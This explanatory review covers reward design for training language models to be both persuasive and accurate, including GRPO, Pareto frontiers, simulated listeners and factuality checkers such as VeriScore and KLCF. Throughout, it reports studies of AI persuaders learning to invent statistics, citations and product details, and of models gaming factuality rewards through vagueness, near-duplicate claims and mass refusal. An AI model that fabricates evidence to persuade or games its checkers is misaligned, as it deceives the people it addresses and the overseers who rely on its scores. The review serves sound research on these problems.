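# Training language models to be persuasive and accurate at once: reward design and the shape of the trade-off

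## Persuasion, accuracy and the frontier between them

Developers can train a language model to change people's minds or to avoid false statements. Both kinds of training score the model's answers and then adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more common. Research on training one model on both scores at once is newer. Few experiments have tested this directly, and most of them use a second language model in place of a human audience.

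Consider a short message in favour of a lower speed limit on residential streets. The town and its figures are invented.

> Fenbridge cut its speed limit from 30 to 20 miles per hour in 2019. Serious injuries on its residential streets fell from 40 in the year before to 28 in the year after. The average car journey grew by less than a minute. Every town that has tried this has had the same result. No parent should have to lie awake worrying about a speed limit.

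One way to score the message is by how far it moves people. Suppose researchers show it to a random half of a large group, then ask everyone how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that their own town should do the same. If readers average 58 and the others average 50, the message scores 8 points. Another way is to measure the share of its checkable statements that are true. It makes four such statements. If the three about Fenbridge are true and the one about every other town is false, it scores 75%. The sentence about parents doesn't affect this score because it contains nothing to check, though it may well have produced some of the 8 points.

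One score can change without the other. Removing the sentence about every other town raises accuracy to 100%, but the effect on readers might fall to 7 points or stay at 8, and finding out would take another experiment. A message containing only the last sentence would have no accuracy score.

### The terms

The persuader is the model that tries to change a belief, and the listener is the person or model that holds it. Some papers use the economics terms sender and receiver. The persuasion effect is the average change in listeners' belief or agreement that the persuader causes, which is 8 points in the example. A verifiable claim is a statement specific enough for a checker (a person, a language model or a search system) to rate as true or false. Claim accuracy is the share of a message's verifiable claims that the checker rates as true.

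Studies apply these definitions in different ways. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had British adults discuss political issues with language models, then compared their opinions, on a 0 to 100 scale, with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The control group accounts for changes in people's answers that are unrelated to the conversation. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used simulated listeners. One model acted as prosecutor in historical London criminal trials, and a second model, acting as juror, rated its belief in the defendant's guilt from 0 to 1. The effect was the juror's final rating minus its initial one.

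Results from the two settings are hard to compare. One small persuader model, prompted but not yet trained to persuade, moved a deliberately stubborn simulated juror by 0.37, or 37 points on a 100-point scale. The average conversation in the British experiments moved people by 9.4 points. The tasks differ too much for this gap to show how much easier simulated listeners are to persuade, but the gap is a reason not to use results from one setting to predict results in the other.

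Measured accuracy also depends on how claims are checked and averaged. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate each claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. To compare models, they averaged the share of accurate claims across conversations, leaving out conversations with no claims. This gives a short conversation the same weight as a long one. If one conversation makes a single true claim and another makes twenty claims of which ten are true, the average is 75%, although only 11 of the 21 claims, about 52%, are true. Wei and colleagues use a narrower measure. Each trial comes with a fixed list of evidence, and their checker flags claims that the list does not support, along with ten other strategies they class as misaligned, such as threats and distortions of real evidence.

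### How training changes a persuader

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. Reinforcement learning makes use of that variety:

1. Give the model a prompt, such as an instruction to argue for the lower speed limit.
2. Draw several answers.
3. Score each one with a reward, for instance the change in a listener's belief.
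4. Adjust the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become likelier and those in low-scoring answers become less likely.
5. Repeat with new prompts, hundreds or thousands of times.

Training does not specify how the model should earn the reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model with rewards only for correct final answers and a set format. Its score on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and during training it began to write much longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried alternatives. A model rewarded only for changing beliefs may likewise learn to present better evidence or to invent evidence, and the reward does not distinguish between the two.

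Guo and colleagues used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, as did Wei and colleagues for their persuaders. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good a score to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If the group has *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the "advantage" of answer *i* is

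$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Answers with a positive advantage become likelier and answers with a negative one less likely. The calculation below uses four invented drafts of the speed-limit message. Draft 4 contains a made-up statistic, and the last two columns show what happens if the trainer takes 8 points off for it.

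| Draft | Belief change | Advantage | Belief change minus penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1.00 | 3 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.33 | 5 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 5 | −0.33 | 5 | +1.00 |
| 4 (made-up statistic) | 11 | +1.67 | 3 | −1.00 |

With persuasion as the only reward, training reinforces draft 4. When the score comes at the end of an answer, GRPO gives every token in that answer the same advantage. Training therefore makes the made-up statistic more likely, along with any sound argument beside it, even if the statistic added nothing to the draft's persuasiveness. With the penalty, training makes draft 4 less likely and drafts 2 and 3 more likely. The checker found nothing false in those two, which may be because their claims are true or because they make hardly any.

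Because answers are compared within a group, a group in which most answers get the same score contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of them are wrong, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). If all four drafts contained a made-up statistic, each would lose 8 points, so the differences between their scores, and therefore their advantages, would not change. A flat penalty can teach a persuader to stop fabricating only if the persuader sometimes produces a draft without fabrication.

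GRPO also limits how much training changes the model. It clips each update so that one lucky draft cannot change the model much, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every text and grows as the trained model comes to favour text that the reference model would rarely write. *DeepSeekMath* weighted the penalty by a coefficient of 0.04, Wei and colleagues by 0.01 and Guo and colleagues by 0.001. Guo and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which let the model move further from its starting point over a long run.

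The KL penalty is a weak safeguard against falsehood when a model is trained to persuade. It depends on how probable a text is, and a made-up percentage in an otherwise ordinary sentence is probably not very unlikely. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, training for persuasion alone more than quadrupled the number of fabricated claims per game even with the penalty in place, so accuracy needs a separate reward.

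### The Pareto frontier

Once a model has two scores, "better" becomes ambiguous. The usual way to deal with this is Pareto dominance. In the definition that *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) gives, one result dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result dominates. On the frontier, neither persuasion nor accuracy can rise without a fall in the other. Here are four invented models:

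| Model | Persuasion effect (points) | Claim accuracy | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 95% | No |
| B | 9 | 88% | No |
| C | 12 | 70% | No |
| D | 8 | 80% | Yes, by B |

B is both more persuasive and more accurate than D, so nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to prefer D. Choosing among A, B and C is harder because the definition does not rank them. A public health agency might choose A, and a campaign that faces no penalty for errors might choose C.

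In the table, moving from A to B raises persuasion by 3 points and lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points, a little over 2 for each point of persuasion gained. Moving from B to C raises persuasion by another 3 points but lowers accuracy by 18, or 6 for each point gained. In this example, the frontier gets steeper as persuasion rises.

These rates of exchange between persuasion and accuracy hold only if A, B and C are the best that anyone can do. Suppose somebody trains a fifth model, E, with an effect of 11 points and an accuracy of 93%. E dominates B, which drops off the frontier. Going from A to E gains 5 points of persuasion and loses only 2 percentage points of accuracy, and almost all of the accuracy loss comes between E and C. A frontier drawn through existing models is always provisional, because it shows only what people have managed so far with particular training methods, topics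 and listeners.

People often confuse whether current models are on the frontier with how steeply it slopes, meaning how much accuracy a model already on it would lose by becoming more persuasive. Finding that the more persuasive models are also less accurate does not answer either question. The models might all be on a steep frontier, or they might equally be well inside a flat one because their developers worked on persuasion and paid little attention to accuracy. A developer whose model is at D should look for a better training method, while a developer whose model is at B has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a point of persuasion.

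Some evidence suggests that models can start out inside the frontier. When Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on examples of successful persuasive conversations, without rewarding accuracy, claim accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points with no significant change in persuasion. Wei and colleagues provide more direct evidence from joint training, which rewarded belief change and penalized misaligned strategies. The resulting persuaders moved the simulated juror further than the starting model did while using fewer of those strategies, so the starting model was inside the frontier. Yet the penalized persuaders moved the juror less than persuaders trained for belief change alone, which suggests that a trade-off remained after these gains. The measure of misaligned strategies covers more than false claims, though, and a human jury might respond differently.

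Interest in joint training grew out of the large political persuasion experiments of 2025. In those experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. The methods aimed only at persuasion, so the results did not show how a model would behave if it were trained for accuracy as well.

If joint training produces high scores for both persuasion and accuracy, the accuracy score may have stopped measuring accuracy because the model trained against it. Guo and colleagues warn that a reward assigned by another model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and they used fixed rules instead for their reasoning tasks. Political argument has no answer key, so a factuality reward for it will usually have to come from a model. In the Fenbridge message, a single edit could be enough to exploit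 such a reward. If "Every town that has tried this has had the same result" became "Towns everywhere are discovering the benefits", a checker might find nothing specific enough to rate. Claim accuracy would then rise from 75% to 100%, but a reader might still believe that the policy has worked wherever a town has tried it.

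## How a persuasion reward is built

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every draft, but the text alone doesn't show whether it would change anyone's mind, so a listener has to react to it. Using people as listeners would be slow. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small persuader on about 14,400 practice conversations. At nine minutes each, the average length of a persuasive chat in the British experiments, these would have taken 2,160 hours of people's time, and training would have stopped before every update to wait for answers. Developers therefore replace the human listener with either a model fitted to records of how people's opinions changed or a language model that plays the listener.

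### Learning from human conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues collected a large set of such records in three survey experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants, 76,977 in all, and covered 707 political issues and 19 language models. They shared one design:

1. Each participant received a random policy and rated three statements about it from 0 to 100, for example that it would have good consequences.
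2. A random draw decided whether the participant would discuss the policy with a model that argued for a fixed position or join the control group. Most of the control group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as dogs or working from home.
3. For the political chats, further draws picked the model, one of eight persuasion strategies, and whether the model received personal information about the participant.
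4. After a chat of two to ten turns, the participant rated the same three statements again.

Hackenburg and colleagues then built a reward model, which is trained to predict a score. They took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one at every turn, so that a seven-turn chat became seven examples of increasing length. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from each partial conversation, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. Participants had given their opinions only before and after the chat, so this prediction provided the missing score for a single reply in the middle. The researchers also trained the model to predict whether the participant had given the latest message a thumbs-up, what the participant would write next, and how the participant would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. These extra tasks were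 meant to keep the model from overfitting, or memorizing its examples.

Each time a participant wrote something, the persuader drafted 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. This method involves no reinforcement learning and leaves the persuader's weights unchanged, so it works even on commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. It also limits how far the persuader's behaviour can shift. Suppose that one draft in a hundred contains a made-up statistic. Even if the reward model always scores such drafts highest, participants will see one in only about 11% of turns, because that is how often at least one of the 12 candidates will contain a made-up statistic. Reinforcement learning on the same score could push the share of such drafts from 1% towards 100%, because each update makes high-scoring drafts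 more common in the next round.

Choosing among candidate drafts raised the persuasion effect of two open models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The average gain on commercial models was only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that the commercial models write more uniform drafts, so there is less difference between them for the reward model to select on. They also consider their results a lower bound, since all the candidates at each turn followed the same persuasion strategy.

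Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a simpler use of the records, training models to imitate the conversations that worked. To find these, they predicted each participant's final opinion from the initial opinion, the issue and personal characteristics such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion most exceeded the prediction, and fine-tuned the two open models on 9,270 of them. This brought no significant gain in persuasion (0.3 points). One likely reason is that a large shift in a single conversation may have had more to do with the participant than with the model's arguments, and imitation copies everything in the conversation either way. Unlike the imitating models, the reward model also learned from conversations that failed.

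None of the reward model's training targets measured accuracy, and the replies it selected were slightly less accurate on average. Its main target was opinion at the end of the chat, which does not distinguish lasting changes from those that fade. When the researchers contacted participants again a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

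### Simulated listeners

A language model that plays the listener can react to any message, including kinds of message that no participant has ever seen. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built training environments of this type. They started from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about a sender who chooses what information to reveal to a rational receiver. They took contested claims from four collections of human arguments and debates, and used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as the listener. After each message the listener picks one of seven stances, from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7). The reward is

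$$r = v(a) - \hat{v}(\mu_0)$$

where *a* is the stance the listener picks, *v*(*a*) is its number on the scale, and the second term is the number to expect from the listener's initial belief μ₀. Moving a listener from 3 to 5 earns a reward of 2. The listener's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the persuader learns.

In the general theory, the sender's payoff can depend on both the receiver's action and the truth. Cheng and You made it depend only on the receiver's stance, so their reward has no term for truth, although they intended the framework for truthful persuasion.

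They trained a 3-billion-parameter persuader against the Llama listener, then tested it on two listeners not used in training. The table shows the average gain on the seven-point scale after three rounds of conversation.

| Listener | Untrained persuader | Trained with PPO | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
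| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The gains carried over to the new listeners, so the persuader had learned more than the quirks of one model. But the differences between listeners are far larger than the effect of training. The untrained persuader moved Mistral six times as far as it moved Llama, and none of the training in the table closes that gap. Which listener is hardest to move also depends on the set-up. When the much larger DeepSeek-R1 was the persuader, Llama was the hardest of the three to move with a single message, while Qwen was the hardest over three rounds.

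### Finer measurements of belief

A seven-point scale is coarse. If all the drafts in a group leave the listener at "somewhat support", they earn the same reward and GRPO learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues get a finer signal from the listener's internal probabilities. After each reply, they copy the conversation, add a yes-or-no question to the copy, and record how much probability the listener puts on each answer. They then discard the copy, so the persuader never sees the question. The score for question *k* after turn *t* is

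$$s_{t,k} = p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k} - p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}$$

which runs from −1 to +1. The average over three questions is the belief state *B*<sub>t</sub>, and the reward for the turn is half the change, (*B*<sub>t</sub> − *B*<sub>t−1</sub>)/2. If the belief state goes from −0.30 to +0.20 in one turn, that turn earns 0.25, even if the listener's visible reply is still a polite refusal. Rewarding the change avoids paying the persuader for a listener who was receptive from the start. The rewards for all the turns also add up to half the total change in belief, so a persuader cannot collect more simply by talking for longer.

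At each turn, the persuader earns a reward based on whether it has understood the listener's worries, whether it is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal. A confident falsehood could raise all three scores. At the end, the persuader earns a separate reward, ranging from +3 if the listener accepts the proposal to −3 if it refuses, plus an adjustment from a model that judges the persuader's strategy. After training on this combination, a persuader with 4 billion parameters won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, such as conversations about health or money, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn rewards.

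Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, worked on how the listener forms its belief in the first place. People depart from rational updating in ways that psychologists and economists have described with formulas, and the researchers made language models follow these formulas. One is Grether's model, which for a yes-or-no question amounts to

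$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}$$

The strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, the rational standard. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant is guilty, then hears testimony that is eight times likelier if the defendant is guilty. The formulas give:

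| How the juror updates | New belief in guilt |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% |
| Stops halfway between the old belief and the Bayesian one | 43% |
| Gives evidence too little weight (β = 0.5) | 41% |
| Gives evidence too much weight (β = 1.5) | 85% |
| Gives the old belief too little weight (α = 0.5) | 80% |

Large models could follow such rules from a prompt, but small ones could not reliably do so. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained small models with a reward for reporting a belief close to the formula's answer, which cut their error by 26.5% on settings outside the training range. They then trained persuaders on court cases, some against purely Bayesian listeners and some against a mixture. Persuaders trained against the mixture changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more, even when the final listener was GPT-5-mini, a commercial model not used in the training.

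These formulas take the strength of the evidence as given. If a listener believes an invented witness, it will update exactly as it would for a real one, no matter how faithfully it copies human psychology.

### How well simulated listeners stand in for people

Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 transcripts, and the reviewers generally found that the simulated listener's opinion moved in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. This shows that the listener's behaviour is plausible, but not that a person reading the same messages would have moved as far. Listener models differ widely in how far their opinions move, so they cannot all match human readers.

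In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from a GPT-5 persuader. About half of the participants barely changed their opinion. The rest changed theirs a lot early on and then moved partly back. An ordinary language model prompted to play the listener did not reproduce these patterns. A second model rated how human the listener seemed in each conversation, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80 and the prompted listener about 65.

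A simulated listener that was built differently scored 81. It keeps a small network of related beliefs, splits each message into separate claims, and adjusts the relevant beliefs up or down for each claim before it replies. The score is encouraging, but it came from a language model that judged 50 conversations of each kind, and it measures how human the listener seems, which is easier to achieve than predicting what a particular person will believe. More important for training, swapping one simulated listener for another changed which persuaders ranked highest, so a reward based on the wrong listener could favour the wrong persuader. The more human listener also doesn't check facts, because it weighs each claim by its direction, relevance and rhetorical style.

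Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports the cognitive formulas. Cheng and colleagues fitted Grether's model to the verdicts of historical judges at London's Old Bailey, using 446 court sessions with 56,623 cases. Stronger language models given the fitted numbers matched the real verdicts more often than models told to play a judge with a described personality, by roughly 5% to 9%. However, Old Bailey verdicts differ greatly from opinions about present-day policy, and most of the simulated listeners in this research have never been compared with real decisions.

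### What these rewards do to honesty

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on audience approval and measured how truthful their writing remained. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the version that the majority preferred. The other also taught it to predict the audience's written comments. Neither method rewarded accuracy, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful.

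The table shows results for the second method with two small open models. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally. GPT-4o checked the messages against their sources for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks).

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
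| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehood rose in five of the six rows. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, and with these included, misalignment rose in nine of ten cases. They report a 188.6% increase in disinformation for Qwen on social media, which is correct but starts from a very low base. Across 1,024 test articles, false posts rose from about 17 to 49. The increase for Qwen in sales is about four messages, too few to support a conclusion. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so training on approval doesn't always make a model less accurate.

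The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the product descriptions, so a false claim could help a pitch win. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, a material that the description never mentioned. A customer who likes silicone would have a reason to choose that pitch and no way to discover the error. Real customers are often in the same position. El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among the simulated customers. That agreement covers only one model and one task, but it suggests that the gains were not merely a product of the simulation.

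Rewarding belief change directly can have stronger effects, which depend on the listener. In the courtroom training by Wei and colleagues, persuaders trained for belief change alone against a neutral juror used false information at a rate of 73% after 100 steps, compared with close to 100% against a stubborn juror. A developer who makes the simulated listener harder to convince, perhaps for realism, may therefore produce a less honest persuader.

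A model rewarded for persuasion could gain by inventing citations, because a reference makes a claim look supported whether or not the source exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examined models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When the prompt asked for citations, the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models but fell from 9% to 1% in the raw ones. This was a prompting experiment on models that nobody had trained to persuade, and answers with more citations had more chances to include a fake. The study also found that a crude reward based on surface features would have favoured the post-trained models' behaviour. A simulated listener that reads only the conversation could make the same mistake, because it can't look up sources.

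## How a factuality reward is built and gamed

A factuality reward needs a checker to judge whether what the model writes is accurate. Researchers have developed checkers mainly for ordinary question answering, where a model explains a subject or writes a biography without trying to persuade anyone. Their training runs included no persuasion reward, so the results show how models respond to a factuality reward alone.

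Most checkers descend from FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to count errors in model-written biographies. It splits a text into short statements and compares each with Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) extended the method to other subjects and used web search. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) presented in *VERISCORE*, added a filter for statements that nobody could check. A reward based on VeriScore takes five steps:

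1. Split the text into claims.
2. Drop the claims that no source could confirm or refute.
3. Search for evidence on each remaining claim.
4. Label each claim as supported or unsupported.
5. Combine the labels into one number.

### From text to labels

The way a checker splits a text into claims affects the score. The Fenbridge message makes four claims, three of them true, which gives 75%. If the checker split the sentence about injuries into three claims (40 injuries before, 28 after, a fall between the two), the message would have five true claims out of six, or 83%. Song and colleagues found that SAFE often splits too finely. From one sentence it extracted four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." FActScore leaves pronouns in its claims, so a claim about film credits can reach the search engine without the person's name. VeriScore's extractor also receives up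 to three sentences before each sentence and one after, so it can replace the pronouns with names.

Splitting an answer into claims is still unreliable. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. They also found that VeriScore counts near-duplicate claims separately, so a model could raise its score by repeating a true fact in slightly different words.

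For the second step, Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. VeriScore ignores opinions, advice and fiction. When three raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's, they preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. The filter finds about two claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in short stories. This makes VeriScore a fairer measure of question answering, because a model shouldn't lose points for an analogy. When VeriScore is used as a reward, however, sentences like the one about parents lying awake go unchecked.

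VeriScore then enters each claim into Google and keeps up to ten results. Annotators found the top result informative for only 35.6% of claims, and the last result for 13.3%. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims in biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. A true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds nothing to support it. A model trained to persuade could therefore lose reward for accurate statements drawn from local newspaper reports, but not for well-known facts.

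The fourth step involves a choice that is easy to overlook. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using the search results:

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

One inconclusive claim mentioned a systematic review without naming it. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged the last two groups into "unsupported". A reward that penalizes unsupported claims would have penalized 144 of the 320, while one that penalizes only contradicted claims would have penalized 9. The second reward would probably not penalize an invented statistic about a small town, which would be inconclusive because few web pages would discuss it.

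VeriScore's mistakes are mostly on the strict side. In the reproducibility study, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. That makes it hard for a false claim to get through, at least until a model is trained against VeriScore. Models tend to learn to exploit a checker's weak spots during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for a different kind of reward, in which a model grades answers against a list of criteria. The paper compared a weak grader, which agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, with a strong one that agreed 92% of the time. Training against the weak grader sharply raised the scores it gave, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong grader, the two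 sets of scores rose closely together.

Errors that make a checker too generous seem especially dangerous. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks for which a program could compute the true reward, damaged one stage of the checking at a time, and trained a small model against each damaged checker. Training against an overly generous checker lowered the true reward in every repeated run. Relaxing a strict checker to treat obscure but true claims more fairly is therefore risky, because it would also let more false claims through.

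Checking is also slow. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model on about 4,000 questions with four answers each. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, so checking 16,000 answers one after another would have taken more than 500 hours. They ran many steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds per answer. Newer checkers change the pipeline itself:

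- *VeriFastScore* (2025) uses one trained model to extract and verify all the claims at roughly the same time.
- FaStFact, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes, searches only for claims it cannot settle confidently in advance, and reads longer passages than search snippets.
- *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and stores the evidence for reuse.

### From labels to a reward

The simplest reward is precision, which is the same as claim accuracy. If a text makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

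$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Precision ignores how much a text covers. VeriScore's own score therefore combines it with recall, which rises with the number of supported claims until it reaches a target *K*, usually the median number of claims for that kind of question:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added separate terms for detail and relevance:

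$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

Here *J* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a binary reward instead. A model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents, without splitting it into claims:

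$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the checker finds no contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A long answer gets no reward if it contains even one contradiction. The reward is binary, which is meant to keep the model from earning partial credit for changes of style that might raise a finer-grained score.

Another approach rewards coverage of known facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, call their method KLCF. Before training, they have the base model answer each question eight times, keep the claims that Wikipedia supports, and remove duplicates and unimportant items. This leaves a checklist of true facts that the model can already state. During training, a checker marks each item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it:

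$$\text{coverage} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradicted}} + N_{\text{missing}}}$$

$$\text{checklist precision} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradicted}}}$$

The checklist can't be used to judge claims outside it, so KLCF uses a small model, trained on verified examples, to estimate whether those claims are true. The truthfulness reward is the average of the model's estimates over all the claims in the answer. In the researchers' preferred version for models without prior supervised training, truthfulness gets half the weight, and coverage and checklist precision get a quarter each. The researchers also add smaller rewards for readability, length and format.

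We can compare these formulas using three invented answers to the question "What happened after Fenbridge lowered its speed limit?" The first makes a single true claim, that serious injuries fell. The second makes ten relevant claims, eight true and two contradicted by the evidence. The third makes ten true claims, but five of them are about the town's medieval market. We set *K* to 10, λ to 0.01 and μ to 0.1, and assume that the truthfulness model makes no mistakes and that the judge prefers only the second answer to the reference answer. Of the ten facts on the checklist, the first answer covers one, the second covers eight and contradicts two, and the third covers five.

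| Reward | One true claim | Ten claims, eight true | Ten true claims, half off the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F₁@K | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Precision, detail and relevance | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Binary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Checklist coverage alone | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| KLCF's three factual rewards | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Precision and the binary reward give full marks to the answer that makes a single claim. Every reward except coverage puts the digressing answer about the medieval market first or joint first. The relevance term adds at most 0.1, too little to offset that answer's lead of about 0.18 before the judge's verdict. Only coverage favours the answer with the most relevant facts, but it would not penalize a false claim about something missing from the checklist. Which answer is best depends on how much harm the two errors do, and none of the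 formulas measures that.

The "+1" in the formula of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues prevents division by zero, but it also halves the precision term for an answer whose only claim is true. Amatya and colleagues point out that the formula therefore rewards longer answers even when λ is zero.

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) scores each sentence in a model's reasoning 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Replacing a false sentence with one that makes no checkable claim therefore raises the score by a point, which could encourage a model trained to persuade to be vague.

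### Short answers and refusals

A model can produce one correct fact much more easily than fifty, so a reward for precision alone encourages it to say less. The KLCF experiments show this by changing only the reward weights. The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter model. Recall and precision are measured on long-answer questions based on Wikipedia. The win rate is the share of questions in another test set for which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

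| Coverage weight | Checklist precision weight | Truthfulness weight | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | | 0.66 | 0.44 | |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 95% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 49% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 37% |

With truthfulness as the only factual reward, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but recall fell by almost half and the judge usually preferred the untrained model. The version with half the weight on truthfulness had higher precision and recall than the untrained model. This suggests that the untrained model had room to improve on both, but that beyond a certain point, raising precision further greatly reduced recall.

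Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a similar effect in the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, when they trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning with their precision term alone did not shorten answers in this way, probably because the "+1" rewards length.

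A model that is allowed to decline may go beyond saying less and refuse to answer at all. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns 3*p* − 1 points on average, so declining scores higher on average when *p* is below two thirds. In four of the researchers' training runs, which left out the preparatory stage or used the settings in the published code, refusals rose to between 97% and 100%. A run with the paper's full recipe avoided this collapse.

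KnowRL's published model, however, declined 93% of 500 short factual questions. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, yet its reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because the measure excludes refusals. In the British persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also excluded conversations without claims from their average accuracy. This is reasonable for measuring how accurate a model's claims are, but a reward calculated that way would not penalize a model for avoiding claims.

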